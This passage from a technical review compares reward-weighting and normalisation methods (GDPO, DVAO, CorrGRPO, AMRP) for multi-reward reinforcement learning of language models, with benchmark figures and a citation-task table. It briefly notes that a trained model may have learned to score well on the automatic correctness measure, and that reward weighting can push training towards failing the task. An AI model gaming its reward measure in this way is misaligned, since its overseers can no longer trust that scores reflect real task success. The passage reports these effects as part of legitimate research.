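Separate normalisation also makes a reward's zero point irrelevant, unlike in a product. If the designer applies weights after normalising, they still take effect when the task reward is tied. In a group where every attempt fails, an auxiliary reward with a weight of 0.01 produces advantages a hundredth of the usual size, whereas in an ordinary weighted sum, normalising the total cancels the weight. MO-GRPO weights its rewards equally and so lacks this protection, which may be why it collapsed to nine-token guesses in the TAG experiments.

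GDPO applies weights after normalising, then normalises the result again across the whole batch. Liu and colleagues found that it raised the AIME accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-1.5B from 23.1% under GRPO to 29.4%, with fewer answers over the length limit. Weights were still a poor way to set priorities. On the 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how many answers were too long, and only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect.

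Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while GRPO with the same conditioned reward reached 53.3%. The share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. With the conditioned reward, lowering the length reward's weight steadily relaxed the limit, as intended. A designer using GDPO therefore has to choose weights, and a success threshold if one reward is to take priority.

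GDPO has not performed well in every test. In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base for accuracy and brevity. Average mathematics accuracy was 39.0% with a weighted sum but 13.4% with GDPO, below the untrained model's 25.8%. Separate normalisation without the batch step reached 38.8%, so the batch step or its settings seem to have caused the drop. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) found that GDPO scored within 0.2 points of GRPO on programming tasks at three of four model sizes and 1.6 points higher at the largest.

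Both papers' methods keep the weighted sum and change only what GRPO divides it by. DVAO divides by the weighted sum of the separate standard deviations, and CorrGRPO by the square root of the summed correlations between rewards. Neither can change the sign of an advantage, so neither corrects a bad trade-off. When only a small auxiliary reward varies within a group, DVAO still produces full-sized advantages, whereas CorrGRPO divides by 1, which keeps the advantages small.

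### Weights that follow the lagging reward

Yuan and colleagues, whose equal sum had collapsed into short wrong answers, keep the sum but adjust its weights during training. In September 2026 they introduced AMRP, which gives reward i, out of K rewards, the weight

wᵢ = K × Uᵢ / (U₁ + … + U_K), with Uᵢ = Sᵢ × Vᵢ × Pᵢ

S grows when a reward's average lags behind the others, V grows when the reward varies a lot relative to its average, and P grows when the reward stops improving. The product sets the weights, but the rewards themselves are still added.

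One of their experiments covers citations. The model answered questions from three retrieved passages and earned one reward for correctness and one for citations that supported its statements. The passages for one question contained the answer, "Rob Davies". The model cited the relevant document and wrote a fluent description of the Department of Trade and Industry, but never gave the name. These are the scores on two sets of questions, out of 100:

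| Model and training | ASQA, correct | ASQA, citations | ELI5, correct | ELI5, citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 52.1 | 57.9 | 22.2 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, equal sum | 58.8 | 82.8 | 18.0 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, AMRP | 63.9 | 89.6 | 23.5 | 59.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 45.8 | 54.7 | 21.7 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, equal sum | 60.0 | 90.3 | 14.8 | 71.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AMRP | 66.1 | 93.8 | 65.3 | 77.0 |

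On ELI5, which asks for long explanations, the equal sum improved citations but correctness fell. On ASQA both improved, so a citation reward does not always reduce correctness. The Llama model's jump to 65.3 should be treated with caution because it comes from a single run. The test also uses the same automatic measure of correctness as the training reward, so the model may partly have learned to score well on that measure. A simpler rule that gives more weight to the lower-scoring reward reached 49.7.

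In mathematics, AMRP raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy to 60.7%, compared with 37.5% under the equal sum and 55.9% before training. Yuan and colleagues did not compare AMRP with a product, a conditional reward or correctness alone, so whether it beats a gate is still unknown.

With AMRP, the designer must put the rewards on comparable scales and choose how strongly the weights react to each signal. In mathematics, average accuracy ranged from 54.5% to 60.7% across the settings tested. By default, the method has no main reward. If a model can satisfy a secondary reward only by failing the task, that reward lags, so AMRP gives it more weight, which pushes training towards failing the task. The designer can build in a fixed preference for the task reward, but in mathematics a 2:1:1 preference for accuracy made little difference, with accuracy at 60.2%.
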